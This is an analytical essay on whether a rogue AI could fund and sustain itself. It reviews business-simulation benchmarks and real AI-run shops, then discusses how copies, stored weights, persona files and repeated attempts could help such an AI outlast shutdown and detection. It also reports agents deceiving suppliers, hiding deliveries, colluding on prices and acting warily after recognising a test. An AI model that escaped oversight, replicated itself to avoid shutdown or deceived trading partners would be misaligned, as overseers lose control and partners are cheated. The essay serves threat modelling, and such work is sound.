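The closest thing to survival data on AI traders comes from simulated companies. Since early 2025, researchers have had language models run these companies for a simulated year or more, and a few have given agents real shops and money. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an early example, used a simulated vending machine business, partly because many scenarios of dangerous AI require the system to acquire capital. Two of the models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs that failed, sometimes because the agent misread a delivery schedule.

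In simulations of this kind, the agent starts with a working business and a way to pay its bills, and nobody cuts off its computing power. It is like a fronted actor whose front never quits, steals or goes to the police. The results are therefore evidence about cash and trouble inside the business, but not about legitimacy or compute suppliers. Premise 2 of the argument leaves out trouble inside the business.

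### A year of online shops

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) put 18 models in charge of online shops on a simulated Chinese marketplace that used data from Alibaba's real ones. Each model played the same simulated year five times, starting each time with ¥100,000 (about $14,000). It could run up to four shops at once. It bargained with suppliers by message, set prices, shipped orders and dealt with returns. Its score was the money it had at the end of the year.

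These shops have the same problem as the joiner waiting for her customers to pay. The agent pays for stock immediately, but the marketplace holds the revenue from each sale for nine days after shipping, and then the agent has to withdraw it. In one example, an order of 40 items cost ¥2,447 and brought in no cash until day 16. A business goes bankrupt if its bank balance stays below zero for ten days in a row.

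OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with an average of ¥1.43 million at the end of the year, about 14 times its stake. Qwen3.5-Plus, one of Alibaba's own models, ended with about ¥1,100. Ten of the 90 runs (11%) went bankrupt, and four models accounted for all ten. Two GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt on day 17, before receiving any revenue.

Only 17 runs were ever overdrawn, and more than half of them went on to fail. Some shortages were avoidable. On 66 of the 177 overdrawn mornings, the shop's marketplace account held enough money to cover the shortfall, but the agent had not withdrawn it.

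GPT-5.5 also had the third-highest average, ¥702,000, even though two of its five runs failed in January. Its other three runs must have averaged about ¥1.1 million or more. All five runs had the same model, starting money and market, and their results differed mainly because the model made different choices each time. One copy's success is therefore weaker evidence about the other copies than their shared weights might suggest. The variation would also make it more useful for copies of an AI actor to pool their cash, since they would be less likely to fail together.

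Some of the bankruptcies probably happened because the researchers told the agents to end the year with as much money as possible, which rewards risk. Of the 14 models that never went bankrupt, the two that earned the most kept the smallest average reserves. Three models always had at least ¥15,000 in the bank, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. An AI actor that cared more about lasting the year than about getting rich could hold more cash and accept slower growth.

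Fraud was common but rarely caused a business to fail. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 were dishonest, and every model bought from some of them. Claude Opus 4.7 spent 0.12% of its purchasing money with dishonest suppliers, and Qwen3.5-Plus spent about 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol spent 18% and still finished first, because the dishonest suppliers that overcharged kept their prices within the ordinary range and the other dishonest ones delivered most of the goods. Real fraudsters might take the money and deliver nothing, especially if the buyer could not go to the police.

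### Whether the agents improved with age

Stinchcombe argued that a firm's risk of failing falls as its workers learn, so it matters whether AI agents learn too. To test whether their agents got better at buying, Fan and colleagues looked at 8,647 cases in which an agent bought the same item again from the same honest supplier. They compared each price with the lowest the agent had already obtained, then shuffled the order of the prices to see how an agent that learned nothing would have done.

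Sixteen of the 18 models did worse than the shuffled version. An agent might bargain a supplier down to ¥105 in March and then agree to ¥120 in June, although it had good reason to insist on ¥105. Seventeen models also completed a larger share of their negotiations with dishonest suppliers late in the year than early on.

Poor memory is one possible reason. A year of trading produces far more text than a model can take in at once, so the software kept deleting the oldest material. The agent could save up to 20 notes that the software would not delete, but only about 2% of its actions involved them. Fan and colleagues couldn't separate this from other explanations, such as a model's weights not changing while it works.

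If AI actors were like these agents, learning would not lower their risk of closing, though growing savings still could. But this weakness might be easy to fix. Better record-keeping software could help, and an actor with its own weights could train on its past dealings if it could afford to. One of the 18 models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, clearly got better prices as the year went on.

### Simulated software companies

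*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models $200,000 and eight employees each for a simulated year, and ran each model three times. The agent chose contracts, assigned staff to them and paid wages that rose with each completed job. About a third of the clients were traps. Once the agent accepted a job from one of them, the work at least tripled and the deadline became almost impossible to meet.

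Only three models consistently ended with more money than they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, and GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 each averaged more than $1 million. Fourteen of the 36 runs went bankrupt, and He and colleagues attribute 47% of the bankruptcies to trap clients. The most successful agents kept notes on which clients had caused trouble and mostly avoided them afterwards.

Other agents worked out what to do and then didn't do it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a correct formula for whether it could finish a job in time, and a rule to take one job at a time. On its next turn it accepted four jobs without checking any. Grok 4.20 noted that it had enough money left for a month. Later, with enough for six days, it took a job from a client whose jobs had always failed.

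Firms use routines to prevent this sort of lapse. A manager may have to approve each contract, or someone may have to enter the available hours on a form. An AI business seems to need similar routines that it can't ignore.

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) set a harder task. The agent had to run a subscription software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Customers' preferences changed and competitors improved their products. The agent had to infer customer satisfaction from cancellations and complaints.

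Only three of the 16 models ended any of their three runs with more than $1 million. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs. Of all 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy, and at least 43 ended with less money than they began with.

A simple program that used no language model finished with $15.8 million, more than any of the models. It kept its prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted its capacity to recent use. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of the program in the simulated market and reported the best one. But it shows that a business could do well there by following a few sensible rules consistently.

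Three models, Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6, never went bankrupt. Their best runs ended with $365,000, $75,000 and $44,000 respectively. They survived by using up their starting money slowly, as firms do in the honeymoon period of the liability of adolescence, so an observer who counted only survivors would have overrated them. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues told the agents to maximize their cash over 50 days, and no model finished above its starting balance.

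The software around a model also affects how well it does. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse in their developers' own coding tools than in a minimal set-up. An AI actor might be able to choose or write better software for itself, and so do better than the same model did in these tests.

### Why these are not exit rates

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) simulated a much longer period, with each of 11 models acting as a company's finance chief for 132 months. Each month the agent could update the accounts, try to raise money or do nothing. Only 16% of runs lasted all 11 years. Larger models were not reliably better, and one with 9 billion parameters did much better than a related one with 397 billion.

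The next table converts the results of the four simulations to yearly bankruptcy rates, assuming the risk was constant. If a share S of runs survives t years, the yearly rate is 1 − S^(1/t). For the finance chiefs, this is 1 − 0.16^(1/11), or 15%.

| Simulation | Models | Length | Runs that went bankrupt | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 18 | 1 year | 11% | 11% |
| Han and colleagues | 11 | 11 years | 84% | 15% |
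| He and colleagues | 12 | 1 year | 39% | 39% |
| Chen and colleagues | 16 | 500 days | 52% | 42% |

The other rows suggest that the 11% doesn't show AI agents are already safer than human owners, even though 20.4% of new American establishments closed in a year. The rate depends heavily on how hard the researchers made the simulation, and they had reasons to make it fairly hard, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. He and colleagues say they chose settings that were difficult enough without being unfair. When Chen and colleagues removed the simulated competitor, their task became much easier.

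The agents could not quit, as the owners in the American figures could, so a simulated business stopped early only if it ran out of money. At least 18 of the runs in the CEO-Bench simulation lost money without going bankrupt, and many human owners would have closed at that point. If Chen and colleagues had counted every money-losing run as an exit, the exit rate would have been at least 90% instead of 52%.

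Fan and colleagues also didn't charge the agents for the computing they used. GPT-5.6 Sol made a profit of ¥363 per action, so a charge for computing would have made little difference. But one version of GLM 5.2 made only about ¥10 per action, and a charge of $1.50 per action would have turned that profit into a loss. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5's best run ended with $12.6 million after using $265 of computing, though only the computing cost was real money.

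The samples are also small. A model that survived all five of its years could still have a 45% chance of going bankrupt each year, because a model with that risk would survive five years in a row about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ = 0.05). And 90 runs by 18 models in one simulated market provide much less information than 90 firms in 90 markets would.

The simulations are better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they fail. In several of them, agents made mistakes that new human owners also make: they bought too much stock before any revenue arrived, took on work they could not finish, or kept dealing with a partner that had already cheated them.

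### The vending machine and the newest models

Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, uses a business of realistic size in *Vending-Bench 2*. Each agent gets $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email and pays a fee of $2 a day. Its business ends if it can't pay the fee for more than ten days in a row.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average on the Vending-Bench list in September 2026, at $15,515. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Claude Opus 5 made $11,182, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. Scores have risen quickly. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, Futurism reported that its average of just over $8,000 was well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro's.

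The best agents are still far behind a skilled person. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times GPT-6 Astra's result. This gap matters little for survival, because an agent that turns $500 into $15,515 can easily cover a $2 fee.

Computing would cost such an agent about as much as its machine does. Andon Labs says a model produces 60 to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in a run. At an illustrative price of $10 per million, a one-year run would cost $600 to $1,000, or about $2 to $3 a day. GPT-6 Astra could easily pay this out of its profits. But the total is more than the $500 an agent starts with, so an agent that paid for its own computing would have to begin selling early.

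Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, came only 12th in a test of running a vending machine for a year. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model identified the test and recalled details of the paper about it. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It also placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices.

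This makes the score hard to interpret. If the suspicion caused the caution, Claude Fable 5.2 might do better in a real market, and simulations might underrate the newest models generally. But a rogue AI would also have reasons to be suspicious, because a new customer really could be an investigator. It might lose business by being too careful, as Claude Fable 5.2 seems to have done.

Competition reduced the agents' earnings. When Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 run rival machines at the same location, their average balances were 12%, 27% and 25% lower, respectively, than when each worked alone. All three still ended far above $500. A market with hundreds of sellers would cut margins further.

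### Real shops

Project Vend was the first well-known attempt to have an AI run a real shop. Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small one in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, gave discounts to most of its customers, and for a time told people to pay into an account that didn't exist.

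Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025, with newer models, better tools and another AI agent as manager. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The manager helped less, since it approved most of the discounts and refunds it was supposed to limit. As in the simulated companies, the agent did better when the rules were built into its work than when it had to remember them.

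These early shops were tiny. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven AI-run vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with total sales of just over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). People at Andon Labs restocked the machines and helped with orders for a fee. An AI actor would also have to find people willing to provide such help and pay them.

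In late 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs installed a vending machine run by an AI agent at the Wall Street Journal, and journalists there tried to make it fail. The agent started with $1,000. The journalists persuaded it to give away almost everything, partly by showing it forged board documents. It bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

Few shops have customers like these, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary trade. It is more relevant to an open actor, which would attract people who wanted to rob or expose it. The machine also went into debt, but it kept running because the companies behind it covered the losses. A trader with no credit would have had to stop when its balance reached zero.

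Andon Labs moved on to a full-sized shop in April 2026, when it opened Andon Market in San Francisco. An AI agent manages the shop, which has a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease. Spread over the lease, the budget is about $2,800 a month. That is unlikely to cover rent and wages, so the shop needs steady sales or more money from its owner.

An agent named Mona runs a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs. In November 2026, the café's computing costs matched or exceeded its sales on many days. On those days, the business failed Qu and colleagues' break-even condition even before counting rent, wages or coffee. Other AI-run cafés might avoid this problem, because a cheaper model, or one that ran less often, could probably handle much of the work. Andon Labs wants to learn what a capable agent does with a café, so it has less reason to economize than an AI actor would.

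Whether these shops stay open is poor evidence of whether they could survive alone. Andon Labs gains publicity and research data from them, so it may accept a loss. It could also close a profitable shop once it had learned enough. Either way, the owner decides, and competition has not yet forced the weak shops to close.

Physical retail is also an odd choice for an AI actor. A café needs premises, equipment and people to make the coffee, and an AI has no special skill with any of these. A business selling translations or software would avoid most of these costs, and the AI could do the work itself.

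### Businesses the agents chose themselves

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, released in December 2026, comes much closer to an AI actor's situation because the agents chose their own businesses and ran them with real money. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each start five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Every business had an American bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, email and web hosting. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

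The agents mostly set up small online services, including one for translation, one for funeral programmes and one with a Santa Claus theme, and all 15 lost money.

| Model | Sales in five businesses | Smallest loss | Largest loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $18 | $254 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $95 | $503 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $130 | $311 | $256 |

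GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and came first because it spent the least. An AI actor that behaved this way could make $1,000 last for over a month, but it would still have no income.

Many human businesses would also sell nothing in a trial as short as three days. Much of the spending may have been on setup and first advertisements, which a business doesn't have to repeat every week. If the losses continued at the average rate of $183 every 77 hours, $1,000 would last about 17.5 days.

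The businesses' main difficulty was finding customers. GPT-6.2 Astra spent an average of $65 per business on advertising, nearly three-quarters of its average loss. Claude Fable 5.2 sold more than the others, but lost $92 for every sale it made. The agents in the OpenLife experiment also struggled to find customers, and they had no bank accounts or payment services. These businesses had both and still struggled, which suggests that lack of legitimacy was not the OpenLife agents' only obstacle.

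The cost of finding customers changes the earlier break-even calculation a good deal. If finding the customer for each attempt adds a cost A, the price must satisfy

p ≥ (C + A) / R

where C is again the cost of an attempt and R the chance of success. In the earlier example of a $20 attempt that succeeds 40% of the time, a cost of $90 per customer would raise the break-even price from $50 to $275. Customers who came back would bring this down, since the actor would pay to find them only once. An AI actor's survival might therefore depend less on how cheaply it worked than on whether it could get its first few regular customers before its money ran out.

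Andon Labs' rules made the search harder. The agents could not contact strangers to offer their services, and they had to sell something customers could not get from a chatbot. A rogue AI could ignore the ban on contacting strangers. It would have more trouble getting around the second rule, because customers would have little reason to buy what a chatbot already gives them.

### How a rogue AI would differ

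None of these agents was rogue. Each tried to make money because somebody had told it to, and each worked within limits that its developer or the researchers had set. Faisal reports that in the trial with real money, GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service. A rogue AI would probably accept them, and so might reach customers that GPT-6.2 Astra did not.

Ordinary models do not always trade honestly, however. In Andon Labs' vending simulations, Claude Opus 5.5 invented past prices and misled suppliers about what they had agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate deliveries. Such tricks save money in a simulation that stops after a year. A real supplier that noticed them could refuse further orders, which would be a serious loss for an AI actor with few willing suppliers. These scores also already include some of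 the gains from cheating, so a rogue AI might gain less from its lack of scruples than one would expect.

Agents in competing businesses also tried to fix prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines and could email one another under false names. They began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum it had proposed. Copies of one AI actor that agreed to share a market would have the same incentive to break the agreement. They might be more likely to keep it, since they could share a goal, whereas each agent in the simulation had its own balance to maximize.

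A rogue AI would also have to hide. It might have to turn down a well-paid job because the client wanted a video call, or move to a more expensive host because the cheap one asked too many questions. None of the results include these costs, because the agents worked openly for their owners and nobody was trying to find them or shut them down.

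## What counts as death for a program that can be copied

In the simulations, bankruptcy ended the run, but a rogue AI whose business went bankrupt could open another or leave the work to a copy of itself. If this is a large advantage, premise 4 is false, because the AI actor does have something to offset its weaknesses. The size of the advantage depends on what counts as the actor's death.

A firm dies when its staff leave, its contracts lapse and nobody follows its routines. A buyer can take over the name and premises, but would have to rebuild most of what made the firm work. An AI's skills and habits are stored in files, which can survive after the money runs out. Its death could mean the loss of an account, the end of a running process, the deletion of every copy of its files, or the end of the goal it pursues.

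### Accounts, processes, files and goals

Losing an account is the nearest equivalent to the exits in official statistics. Suppose an AI runs a translation agency through a front, the agency goes bankrupt, and the AI starts a web shop a week later. The statistics would show one exit and one birth, though the same trader ran both businesses. A carpenter whose firm goes bankrupt may also start another. An AI actor is therefore more like a founder than a firm, and survival rates for firms underestimate how long an AI or a founder keeps trading.

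A process can stop without destroying anything. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) puts the price of commercial storage at €20 to €25 per terabyte per month. At that price, an AI could store the 5-terabyte model from the earlier example for €100 to €125 a month, whereas running it would cost about $3,070 a day. By contrast, a firm that suspends trading usually still owes rent, and its staff look for other jobs.

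A paused copy with no money is worse off. It can't look for customers, and the storage company will probably delete its files if nobody pays. It also can't restart without a timer on a server, a person or another copy. It is dormant if another copy checks on it every week, but a file on a forgotten disk is effectively dead until somebody finds it and runs it. Pausing stops the losses of an unprofitable business but doesn't make it profitable, and the model falls further behind its rivals while it waits.

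Some experiments treat running out of money as death. In the OpenLife experiment, Masumori and colleagues counted an exhausted budget as "operational death", although an agent's files would still exist and a new allowance could restart it. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes Spore.fun, a contest in which an AI agent "dies" if the market value of its cryptocurrency token falls below a set level. Whatever is left in its wallet goes back to the parent agent that produced it, whereas a firm's remaining money goes to its creditors.

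Deleting every copy of the files would be a more final death, but nobody could be sure it had happened. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, cites the malicious program Emotet as an example. Police from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year. Emotet had human operators who could rebuild it. A rogue AI without such operators might find it harder to come back, or it might do the rebuilding itself.

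An AI can also lose its original goal while its files survive. Suppose an AI escapes in order to prove theorems, and its copies edit their own instructions as they go. Only the copies that drift into running scams can pay for their servers. After enough copying, the lineage (the original and all its descendants) might do nothing but run scams. The original goal would be lost, but people would still have to deal with a rogue AI.

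For estimating survival odds, it is most useful to count an AI actor as dead when no copy is running and nothing is likely to start one that pursues its goal. This definition leaves open whether a copy is the same individual. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) reviews several views on the unit of AI identity, such as a single running instance or a persona that many instances share, and notes that two systems could have the same kind of self and still be separate subjects. The practical issue for a trading AI is whether it values a copy's survival as it values its own, because an AI that cared only about its present process would have little reason to leave copies behind.

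### Passing a personality to another model

Some agents can move to a different model without taking any weights. OpenClaw, a popular free program for running AI agents, keeps an agent's personality, values and memory in text files. At the start of every session, the agent reads the file that describes who it is, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*. The OpenLife agents used the same software, and one of them, sami, rewrote its file around a greeting: "To the next self who wakes up: good morning. Start reading here."

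The files that make an OpenClaw agent distinctive take up about 50 kilobytes, according to *Personality Self-Replicators*, whereas a model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte. The essay describes copying weights out of a laboratory as quite difficult for the leading models of early 2026, though it may be easier for later models. Copying the text files was easy even then. If such an agent lost its host or its model, it could resume elsewhere within minutes, provided it had saved the files and could pay for a new model.

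It is less clear whether the same agent would resume. In April 2026, *persona self replication experiment* tested this with an "awakened" character from Reddit that talks a lot about becoming a self. The researchers trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to favour the character. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the character then specified what a successor should preserve, and the two models wrote 50 conversations as training material. The researchers trained an ordinary GPT-4o on these conversations, as well as Llama-3.3-70B, a model from a different company.

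They then showed 50 pairs of answers to the original and asked which answer in each pair was its own. It chose correctly 58% of the time against the GPT-4o copy and 52% against the Llama copy, where guessing would give 50%. Both copies could see the character's description as they answered. With only 50 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be 65%, so the original may have had some ability to tell the copies apart. But it was also a poor judge, since it picked an untrained GPT-4o's answer as its own in 39 of 50 pairs when that model answered from the description alone.

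The experiment compared how the answers sounded. It did not test whether a copy would pursue the same aims or be as good at business. After an AI actor moved to a new model, its trading skill would come mostly from that model, so the move could make it better or worse at making money even if its character stayed the same.

Characters like this one spread in 2025, when users pasted prompts into ChatGPT. They depended on OpenAI's model, so the company was able to stop the spread and end nearly all of them. It trained its models against them, sent suspicious conversations to a different model, and withdrew GPT-4o from the chat interface. The prompts still exist, but pasting them into other models doesn't reliably bring back the same character, so most of these characters have files but nothing to run on.

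### A hundred copies

If each of 100 copies independently has a 5% chance of surviving, the chance that all of them die is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, and the chance that at least one survives is 99.4%. On these assumptions, an AI that could afford the copies would have far better odds than any new firm.

The result changes if a *shared cause*, one event that ends many copies at once, accounts for most of the danger. Let q be the chance that a shared cause ends every copy, s the chance that a copy survives if that doesn't happen, and n the number of copies. Then

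P(at least one survives) = (1 − q) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

If a shared cause has a 90% chance of ending all hundred copies of a program, and each copy otherwise has a 50% chance of surviving, then each copy has a 5% chance of surviving overall (0.1 × 0.5). But the chance that at least one survives is only about 10%.

| Chance that a shared cause ends all | Each copy's chance otherwise | Each copy's overall chance | At least one of 100 survives |
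|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 95% | 100% | 5% | 5% |

The average number of survivors is five in every row, so we can't work out the lineage's chance of survival from the survival rate of single copies, however accurate that rate is.

Extra copies soon stop improving the odds of survival. If a shared cause has a 90% chance of destroying every copy, and each copy otherwise has an independent 50% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one of ten copies survives is 9.99%. Another 90 copies add almost nothing. Differences between copies help much more. If the hundred copies formed five groups with nothing in common, each facing its own 90% risk, the chance that at least one copy survived would rise to 41%.

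Copies also have to share the money. Dogariu and Pouwelse demonstrated this with a simple program that distributes videos, runs on rented servers, and contains no language model. Every twelve hours, each copy checks its Bitcoin balance and either renews its lease, pays for a new copy, or waits. A copy that can't renew its expiring lease sends its remaining money to the richest copy still running. Dogariu and Pouwelse tested the program in a simulated server market with a simulated Bitcoin network.

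Starting with €10,000 and no income, the program made all its copies within 25 days and reached 33 servers. The last one expired on day 153. A server cost €3.27 a day, so the money could pay for 3,061 server-days however the program divided it, enough to run a single server for more than eight years. An AI actor without a profitable business would therefore shorten its life by copying itself early.

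With income, by contrast, the program usually had between 40 and 80 servers running, with 268 births and 190 deaths over 510 simulated days. The typical server lasted only 60 days, but those with money to spare kept replacing the dead ones. This shows that a lineage can last a long time even when its copies die often, provided that enough money comes in. It isn't evidence that such a program could earn enough to cover its rent, since Dogariu and Pouwelse set the income at ten times the rent, though about half the payments got lost.

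### Which causes copies share

Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a trick that cheats one copy will probably cheat others. Moving some copies to a different company's model might help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One pair of models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

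Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found something similar in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 questions with known outcomes, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. But the measure overstates how alike the models are, because an unexpected event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common.

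Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any such finding depends on how one defines independence and on which models and questions one includes. People answering independently would also tend to choose the same wrong answer if it were very tempting, so a comparison with random guessing can make models look less independent than they are. Even so, an AI actor would be unwise to count on a second model to avoid the first one's mistakes.

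Copies with the same flaws don't always fail together. In the simulated online shops, some runs of GPT-5.5 went bankrupt and others did very well. Copies can also start to behave differently as they gather different memories. Two of the OpenLife agents, sami and uro, ran on the same Claude model, yet sami mostly wrote essays and uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music. A lineage whose members have different histories would have more chances to find a business that works, but its members might also stop agreeing on what to use the money for.

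Relying on one supplier is easier to fix, if the actor can afford a second. All the servers in Dogariu and Pouwelse's design came from one company, so a price rise or an outage would have hit every copy. Coordination created another weakness, because each copy checked for new code every minute and installed whatever it found without verifying who had written it. One stolen password could have given an attacker control of the whole group. Copies that never communicate avoid this danger, but they can't warn one another or share money.

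The OpenLife agents designed a way for a group to rescue its members and called it an Escape Pod. An encrypted copy of an agent may start elsewhere only after the other members agree that the agent's host is dead. This would help if one server were lost, but not if an event removed the whole group.

A falling market is another shared cause of death, but the most dangerous one may be someone determined to hunt down the copies, because whatever exposes one copy, such as a payment pattern or a habit of phrasing, can expose the rest. New firms seldom face anything like this, since one café's failure doesn't give anyone a way to close the others.

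### Experience before founding

A copy keeps whatever skill the original had, and founders' skills do seem to matter. In *Pre-entry experience and the heterogeneity in startup performance*, Bahoo-Torodi, Fontana and Malerba (2026) followed 1,255 American AI startups, founded between 1980 and 2014, until the end of 2020. They grouped the startups by where the founders had worked, including supplier industries, which made the chips, software and computers that AI firms used, and user industries, which bought AI products.

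| Founders' previous work | Startups | Failed by end of 2020 | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI industry | 107 | 5 | 4.7% |
| Supplier industries | 311 | 19 | 6.1% |
| Universities | 290 | 23 | 7.9% |
| User industries | 386 | 33 | 8.5% |
| Unrelated work or none | 161 | 24 | 14.9% |

Bahoo-Torodi and colleagues estimated that founders from the AI industry had a 71% lower risk of failure than those with unrelated backgrounds, after adjusting for founding team size, funding and other differences. The risk was 54% lower for founders from supplier industries.

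The exact percentages may be unreliable. Only five startups in the AI-industry group failed, and the study probably missed many failures because it counted a company with a working website as alive. It also counted acquisitions as successes, and well-connected founders may find it easier to sell a failing company. Employers may also have hired people who would have done well anyway. But other research has similar findings. Yang and Aldrich also found a lasting benefit from industry experience, and Cao and Posen's *When Does the Pre-Entry Experience of New Entrants Improve Their Performance?* draws on studies of industries as different as cars, tyres and medical devices.

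Training partly resembles this experience. Bahoo-Torodi and colleagues list what founders bring from earlier jobs: technical know-how, knowledge of the market and its rules, organizational routines, and social ties. A large model is trained on more text about technology, tax and bookkeeping than any founder could read, so it starts with plenty of know-how. Its knowledge of the market is less reliable, because prices and rules change after training ends. It can also describe good routines, but agents in the simulated companies often wrote sensible rules and then ignored them.

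University founders may be the closest human comparison to an AI actor. They typically know the science but lack experience selling and running a business. Their startups failed less often than those of founders with unrelated backgrounds. But Bahoo-Torodi and colleagues attribute the survival advantage of founders from related fields mainly to those from supplier industries, who had seen how customers used the technology. If the comparison is right, training should help an AI actor less than a few years of trading would.

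Training also gives a rogue AI little advantage over competitors who use AI. A founder's experience is valuable partly because her rivals lack it, but honest firms can rent models with training similar to the rogue AI's.

### What a copy does not inherit

A copy made after a year of trading could inherit its predecessor's notes as well as its training. The notes might record which clients paid late, which suppliers cheated and what prices customers accepted. A human founder who leaves her employer takes only what she remembers and is free to use. The notes are useful only if the copy can find the right one at the right time. Masumori and colleagues tested this with twelve questions about sami's memory, and their best method scored an average of 2.53 out of 3 for relevance. The test was small, and an AI business would have far more to remember.

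Contacts are harder to pass on. A copy can inherit a customer list, but the customers know the old business and have no reason to trust a stranger with a new name. The copy could keep the old name and its reputation, but then a complaint, a lawsuit or an exposure would affect every copy that used the name. An AI actor must therefore choose between sharing its reputation and keeping its copies' risks separate. A chain of shops faces the same choice, but a scandal is less likely to destroy the whole chain.

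Local knowledge may not transfer at all to a new place or trade. Notes on which hosting companies in one country ask few questions are little help in another, and they go out of date. This matters less for ordinary online work, since a copy can usually stay in the same market. An AI that moved to a new market to avoid competing with other copies would lose most of what they had learned.

### Trying again

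A failed human founder may have lost her savings and several years, and few people can go through that many times. Trying again doesn't seem to make founders much safer. In Bahoo-Torodi and colleagues' study, 39% of the lead founders had started a company before, but this made no significant difference to the risk of failure. A program that can be copied could make many more attempts, because it loses only the money it spent and some time with each failure. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, the program would have a better than even chance of at least one success after 14 attempts, and a 90% chance after 45.

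Repeated attempts help an actor only if they differ. By the ruin formula, ten successive tries at the same business with $1,000 each have exactly the same chance of losing everything as one try with $10,000. An actor gains by trying different products or markets, dropping the bad ones early and putting its remaining money into the best. Human investors do this by backing many firms at once. A rogue AI could do it alone, though one trading through a front would often need a new company each time, and perhaps a new person to sign for it.

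Most commercial failures would attract no attention. If an online translation service sells nothing and closes after a week, nobody has a reason to investigate. For failures like this, premise 4 is wrong about an actor that can afford many varied attempts, because no ordinary founder can fail so often at so little cost.

When an attempt ends in discovery, banks, hosts and investigators can learn from it. Suppose the first attempt has a 5% chance of success and each failure lowers the next attempt's chance by a fifth, to 4%, then 3.2%, and so on. The AI's overall chance of success would never exceed about 22%, however many times it tried. The AI could also learn from its failures, and its odds would improve if it learned faster than the people looking for it. But sharing one useful clue, such as a reused payment address, would be enough for those people to stop many later attempts.

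## Detection and shutdown, and the record of illegal organizations

Most firms close because too few people want what they sell. A rogue AI could fail for the same reason, but people might also shut it down even if its business was doing well. Its developer would want to recover or delete it, and governments would probably treat it as a threat.

Business statistics contain almost nothing about the danger of being detected and shut down, because the authorities rarely try to eliminate ordinary firms. A health inspector who closes a café usually wants the owner to clean the kitchen and reopen. Regulators sometimes close a firm for good, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts every closure alike, so its figures don't separate these cases from the rest. Businesses that the police want to eliminate seldom report their employees to the government, so they rarely appear in the figures.

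Illegal organizations are a second reference class. They can't go to court or bank openly, much like an AI that doesn't hide that it is one, and the police want to close them. Two kinds are well documented because they operate partly in public. Darknet markets are websites, reachable only with special software, where people sell drugs and other illegal goods. Ransomware groups break into organizations' computers, lock the files and demand payment to unlock them.

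### How long they last

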